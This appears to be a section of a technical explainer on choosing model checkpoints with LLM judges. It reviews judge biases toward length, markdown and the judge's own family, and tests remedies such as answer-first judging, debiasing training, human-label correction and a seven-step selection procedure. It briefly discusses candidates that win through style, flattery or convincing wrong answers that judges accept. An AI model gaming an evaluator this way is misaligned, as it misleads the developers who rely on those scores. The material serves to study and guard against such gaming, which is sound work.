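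In a sweep, averaging over different judges should help most with biases that differ in direction from judge to judge. Family preference is the clearest case. In the preference-leakage experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured the student model trained on its own outputs. Averaging their verdicts cancels these two biases if they are equally strong.

The example of 16 candidates shows how much the winner's gains depend on the shared part of a preference. With unlimited prompts and the averaged verdicts of five judges, each as biased as the original, the winner's expected gains over the average candidate would be as follows:

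| Share of the style reward's variance common to all judges | Gain in quality | Gain in style reward |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (the same as one judge) | 2.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Two thirds | 2.2 points | 3.6 points |
| One third | 2.5 points | 2.6 points |
| None | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |

That share, estimated roughly from Soumik's scores, is about three quarters for markdown and a quarter for length. A similar panel would therefore do much more to stop a sweep from selecting long answers than to stop it from selecting heavily formatted ones. Five judges are too few for a precise figure, and the estimate depends on which five a team uses.

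The most accurate judges don't always make the most useful panel. In a study of 32 judges, Li and colleagues formed panels from the five or seven most accurate, then replaced at most two members with less accurate models that made different errors. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their errors were more varied. Hossain and colleagues had mixed results when they combined strong and weak judges. On one dataset, their panel of 11 reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. On another, the panel of 11 did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Both teams needed trusted labels to find out which combinations worked.

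## Which remedies help when a judge must choose?

Tests with an answer key, and direct human comparisons of the leading candidates, protect best against a bias that judges share. Better prompts and special training can make a judge's individual verdicts more accurate, but no published experiment appears to show that they change which version wins a sweep. Re-scoring the winner on new prompts corrects for luck but not for the judge's bias.

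### Better instructions for the judge

The easiest remedy is to rewrite the judge's prompt. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tried several strategies on 400 MT-Bench pairs that people had labelled, about a quarter of them as ties. The baseline was a short prompt asking for a verdict and a reason. Another prompt required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined strategy also asked for scores on five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. It presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted.

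The first three columns below show agreement with the human labels. The last two show the preference for padded answers, on the earlier scale from −1 to +1.

| Judge | Short prompt | Reasoning | Combined | Padding preference, short prompt | Padding preference, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
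| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The combined strategy improved Claude's results by 11.5 points, Flash's by 7.5 and Llama's by 4.5, but only the gains for Claude and Flash remained statistically significant after correcting for the 20 combinations of judge and strategy tested. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. Part of Flash's gain probably came from declaring more ties, on 16% of pairs with the combined strategy compared with 4% with the short prompt.

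Agreement rose, but bias did not fall to match. Under the combined strategy, four of the five judges preferred padded answers more than before, although with 50 pairs some of these changes could be chance. The same strategy moved Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.73, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.74 and Llama's from 0.40 to 0.35. Reasoning alone reduced the markdown preference more, to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two human readers preferred markdown 57% of the time, which corresponds to a score of 0.14, so reasoning removed roughly a third of Claude's excess over the human score and a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

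The best prompt also depends on the test. On LLMBar, where the worse answer has superficial appeal, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0% and Llama's from 66.5% to 70.5%. The combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy to 53.5%. The five criteria alone lowered it to 58.5%, so order swapping explains only part of the drop. Soumik recommends reasoning as the default for an untested judge.

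These were all tests of single verdicts. At the study's prices, using the combined strategy for a sweep of 16 candidates on 500 prompts would cost about $8 with Flash or $120 with Claude, so cost is seldom a reason to keep the short prompt.

Soumik also suggests removing formatting before judging, or telling the judge to disregard it, but reports no test of either. Telling the judge may do little, since an instruction to ignore length left at least 97% of verdicts unchanged in Hou and colleagues' experiment. Removal is more dependable, because the judge can't reward markdown if a program has deleted the headings, bullet marks and bold type from every answer. But removal also deletes structure that helps readers, and it doesn't hide the formatting completely, since a list without its bullets still reads like a list.

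### Having the judge answer first

On questions with a checkable answer, changing the order of the judge's work can have a far larger effect. Zhou told a judge to recompute each arithmetic problem and then check the proposed answer, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own final answer before using the proposed one, although the proposed answer was visible both times.

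Zhou explains the difference with a simple bound. Suppose the judge works out its own answer independently and accepts a proposed answer only if the two match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})\le 1-q ,$$

where $q$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the candidate got wrong. In Zhou's test this limit was about 7%. The recomputing judge's 71.9% is ten times higher, which means that its "own" solutions were not independent of the answers it was checking. A team can run the same check on any judge by comparing how often it accepts wrong answers with how often it fails the same problems alone.

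In a sweep, all candidates answer the same prompts, so the judge can solve each problem once without seeing any candidate's answer. For 500 problems and 16 candidates, the judge writes 500 solutions instead of 8,000 verdicts, and a program can check the candidates' answers against those solutions. But when the judge's solution is wrong, a candidate with the right answer loses credit, which is how the ranking flipped in Dorner and colleagues' example. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the answering model had missed, but a judge no better than the candidates would be much less useful.

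The answer-first method has no clear counterpart for essays or advice, which have no final answer to match. A judge that wrote its own essay first and then looked for a similar one might reward essays for resembling its own. Even on arithmetic, the evidence comes from single verdicts in training experiments. Zhou also used answer-first verdicts as the training reward, and the judge accepted no wrong answers throughout.

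### Training the judge to resist bias

Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, also tried to train biases out of judges. They had GPT-4o write additional bad answers to questions from an existing dataset. Each answer contained a subtle error and a lot of one trait that biases judges, such as a confident tone. For biases such as position, they instead changed how the answers were presented. They first trained the judge briefly to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the better answer.

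| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct verdicts overturned by an added bias | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Same method without biased examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| With biased examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

Ordinary training as a judge accounts for about 6 of the 16 points, and training on the biased examples accounts for the other 10. The final judge scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on each of four general tests than the judge trained without those examples, but it still beat the untrained model on all four.

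The last row suggests that the trained judge may overcorrect, because it did better on pairs with an added bias than on the original pairs. In the training data and most of the test, the worse answer has the biasing trait, so a judge can do well by marking that trait down wherever it appears. A judge that does this might select a needlessly plain or timid version from a sweep. Testing it on pairs where the better answer has the confident tone would show whether it overcorrects.

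Most teams can get similar resistance without training a judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no additional training, had 10.2% of its correct verdicts overturned. Training the small judge took eight A100 processors and thousands of prepared examples, which makes more sense for a team that needs a small, cheap judge for very many verdicts. The tests covered only single verdicts.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

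A human-labelled check set can reveal a preference that every judge shares. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines many AI verdicts with a few human ones to rank whole models, so its tests are closer to a sweep than those of the other remedies here.

The method first separates each judge's view of the models from its position bias, much as *BayesJudge* does for a pair of answers. It then extracts the scores the judges have in common and adjusts them using human comparisons.

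How much the human labels can change the ranking depends on the version of the method. In the simplest version, the judges' verdicts fix the common scores and the human labels set a single multiplier. The multiplier can stretch the scores or reverse the whole ranking, but it can't reorder only some of the candidates, so a preference for formatting that the judges share remains in the scores. The adaptive version fits the judges' verdicts and the human labels together, which lets the human labels reorder individual candidates. The weight on the judges' verdicts is set by estimating how well each fit would predict a human comparison that was left out.

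Cai and colleagues also derive when the judges' scores are worth using. Let $N$ be the number of candidates, $n_H$ the number of human comparisons, and $\Delta$ the average loss in predicting a human verdict (in log loss) because the judges' common scores are wrong. For large samples, a fit with the single multiplier beats human labels alone when

$$n_H\,\Delta<\frac{N-2}{2}.$$

For 16 candidates, the right-hand side is 7. If the judges' scores typically misstate the chance of a human preference by 7 percentage points, $\Delta$ is about 0.01, and human labels alone do better after roughly 700 comparisons. If the typical error is 3 points, human labels alone need nearly 4,000 comparisons to do better. Judges are therefore most useful when human labels are scarce, and their bias matters more as labels accumulate.

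The team tested DIAL with 21 judges on three sets of human comparisons, covering 20, 6 and 5 models. On the 20-model set, Chatbot Arena, DIAL agreed well with a held-out human ranking even when it had few labels. With fewer than 800 human comparisons, a ranking could not always be computed from human labels alone, because a model that has won every comparison has no finite best estimate of its strength. Above 800, DIAL had only a small advantage over human labels alone. A competing method beat human labels alone by 0.017 to 0.056 in Kendall's tau, which amounts to ordering about two to five more of the 190 pairs of models correctly, and scored within 0.013 of DIAL's adaptive version.

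Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Even a fairly good judge may save less. In the earlier example of candidates with win rates of 54% and 50%, a team using only human labels needs about 1,250 comparisons per candidate. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of comparisons, with errors equally common in both directions, the team still needs about 800 human-labeled comparisons per candidate with the best use of unlimited AI verdicts.

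Having people compare the two candidates directly saves more. The better one should win about 54% of the time, and the team needs roughly 625 comparisons in total instead of 2,500. This makes direct comparison a better use of scarce human time if only a few candidates remain.

### Testing the judge on the choice it will make

Before relying on a judge, teams often check how well its scores correlate with reference scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows how misleading that can be. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which might look acceptable. But when the judge chose the best answer to each prompt, the benefit was small. Landesberg measures this as

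$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks}-\text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best picks}-\text{quality of random picks}} .$$

Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, when guessing would manage about 25%.

Most of the correlation came from the prompts. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and both sets of scores reflected this. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to a prompt tied 67% of the time.

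Asking the judge to compare two answers directly helped. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised both recovery figures. With four answers per prompt, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, though few prompts had all the necessary comparisons. In another test with a strict token limit, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once.

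Landesberg studied how to choose an answer for each prompt, so only some of this applies to choosing checkpoints. All the candidates in a sweep answer the same prompts, so an easy or hard prompt cannot affect their ranking. A correlation that comes mostly from differences between prompts therefore reveals little about a judge's ability to choose a checkpoint. A more relevant check is to see whether the candidates' average scores from the judge match their average scores from people.

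The 21%, however, does not predict the result of a sweep, because averaging over 500 prompts reduces the judge's random errors on single prompts. Averaging also makes ties less harmful. Their main effect in a sweep is that a team using single-answer scores needs more prompts.

Landesberg also found that adding deliberately bad answers to the test raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, with no change to the judge. A judge that does well on a benchmark of very different answers may therefore do much worse on fifteen checkpoints from one run. A team should test its judge on answers from its own candidates.

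Across five judges, rescaling the judge's scores to match the reference scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery, because rescaling does not change the order of two answers to the same prompt. Landesberg describes the reference scores as a proxy for true quality. If they favour the same style as the judge's scores, choosing answers for that style would raise recovery even if the answers were no better.

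### Changing the rule for picking the winner

Hu and Tang tested several stricter rules for accepting a winner in their instruction-rewriting loops, meant to protect against luck. None led to higher held-out accuracy at the end of whole runs than simply keeping any rewrite that scored higher. One rule required the winner to pass a significance test. Another chose a rewrite on half the items and kept it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. A third used pilot runs to estimate how often rewrites did harm, and discounted the measured gain accordingly.

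One possible reason is that reusing the same items already makes the simple rule strict, because a new rewrite has to beat the current instruction's score even if luck inflated it. With 16 items, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an already selected instruction were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that Hu and Tang's model predicted for fresh items. Hu and Tang do not claim to have established the cause.

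A stricter rule helps even less when the team must keep one candidate from a single sweep. If all the candidates have answered the same number of prompts and the team has no prior reason to favor any of them, the one with the highest score is also the best guess, because discounting every lead by the same fraction doesn't change the order.

Checkpoints are a partial exception because neighbouring epochs are usually similar. In the *Instruct-SkillMix* run, epoch 11 scored 52.8% on the held-out prompts, but the average for epochs 10 to 12 was 45.0%, about what epochs 7 and 9 each scored. Averaging neighbouring epochs would have shown that epoch 11's score was lucky, without any new data.

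A threshold is useful when the team can also keep its current model. For independent errors, Hu and Tang give the best threshold for a measured gain as

$$\tau=-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true gain of a new candidate over the current model, $s$ is the standard deviation of those gains, and $e$ is that of the measurement error. If new candidates are on average 2 points worse, with $s$ = 2 and $e$ = 2.24, the winner should lead by at least 2.5 points. The formula gives the best result for one decision and requires good estimates of $\mu$ and $s$, which few teams have.

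Scoring on fresh items helps more with reporting the gain than with choosing the winner. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items not used in selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. With 16 validation items, the validation scores of two established automatic prompt-writing systems, GEPA and MIPROv2, overstated their gains by 26 and 7 points.

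A team can also use the scores it already has to correct for the winner's curse, by reducing the winner's lead by the fraction of the variance that is due to sampling error. Hu and Tang found that discounts of this kind brought the winners' average to within 0.6 points of the held-out result, although estimates from a single run were imprecise. For searches that keep adapting to the same benchmark, they point to SIREN, a method that uses held-out data to give error margins for the whole procedure under stated assumptions.

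These corrections address luck but not bias, because an AI judge that favored the winner's headings in the first test will favor them just as much in a new one.

### Limits and pass marks

Another approach is to remove the extreme candidates before the judge ranks the rest. No published study appears to have tested this directly, but the selection arithmetic suggests it could work well.

In the earlier example of 16 candidates and 500 prompts, the winner's answers are about 75 words longer than average. If the team sets a target length in advance, equal to the sweep's average, and drops every candidate more than 60 words (one standard deviation) away from it, about 11 of the 16 remain. The winner's answers are then only about 25 words longer than average, and its expected gain in quality rises from 1.7 points to 1.9, even though there are fewer candidates to choose from. This assumes that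 length and quality are unrelated. If the longest candidates are also the best, the limit discards them.

On questions with known answers, a team can require a candidate to express doubt more often in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A simple cap on expressions of doubt would be a mistake, because doubt is useful when the model is likely to be wrong. To test for flattery, the team can write prompts in which the user asserts something false and count how often the candidate agrees. OpenAI had no such release test when it launched the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

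Tests with an answer key, which Zhou calls hidden anchors, can also catch convincing errors. In Zhou's five Gemma runs, such a test showed that the large differences in the judge's pass rate were almost unrelated to correctness.

The answer key can also provide an early warning. Zhou calculates the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted by multiplying the candidate's error rate by the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. Across the experimental settings, the higher this share was before training, the further the judge's pass rate later exceeded accuracy. In a sweep, a high share is a reason to be suspicious of a candidate even if it has the best win rate.

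A pass mark should reject clear failures, but not candidates that score slightly lower by chance. With 500 questions and 80% accuracy, a candidate's score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the team rejects only candidates that score at least 5 points below the sweep's median, a candidate of typical accuracy has less than a 1% chance of failing. The pass mark tests only the skills that the answer key covers, so a good score in arithmetic doesn't show that a candidate gives sound advice.

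### A procedure for sixteen candidates

The following procedure combines these remedies for a team with 16 candidates and 500 open-ended prompts. No one appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Before seeing any judge scores, the team sets a target length and decides which failures would rule a candidate out. It then generates all the answers and counts words, headings, list items and expressions of doubt. *Basis: reasoning from the selection arithmetic.*

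2. The team drops candidates that miss the length limits or fail the tests with an answer key. *Basis: partly evidence.* Zhou's experiments show that a key exposes errors that judges accept, but the cut-offs are the team's own choice.

3. People label about 200 pairs of answers from the remaining candidates, and the team tests two or three judges from different families on them. It checks overall agreement and whether each judge's errors favour longer or more heavily formatted answers. With 200 pairs, agreement has a standard error of about 3 points, so this reveals only large problems. *Basis: evidence from single choices.* Landesberg showed that easy pairs make a judge look better than it is.

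4. The chosen judges compare every remaining candidate with one fixed baseline, in both orders, and reason before each verdict. A program first removes the markdown, unless formatting is part of the task. The team averages the verdicts. *Basis: mixed.* Order swapping and reasoning have support from tests of single verdicts, while removing markdown rests on reasoning.

5. The team keeps the top three candidates instead of only the first. With 500 prompts, the difference between two win rates can have a standard error of about 3 points, so a small lead means little. If all three write in the style that the judges favour, the team replaces the third with the best plainer candidate. *Basis: statistics for the shortlist, reasoning for the replacement.*

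6. People compare the three finalists directly on new prompts, in random order and without knowing which version wrote which answer. With 200 comparisons for each of the three pairs, each result has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The raters check facts and look for unearned praise, since quick human ratings can reward flattery too. *Basis: reasoning.* Human labels can overrule a preference that all the judges share, but no published study appears to have measured the benefit for checkpoints.

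7. If the human comparisons do not separate the finalists, the team keeps the one closest to its target length, or the cheapest to run. It reports the chosen version's result on prompts that played no part in any earlier step, with an error margin. *Basis: evidence for the fresh prompts, from Hu and Tang's loops, and reasoning for the tie-break.*
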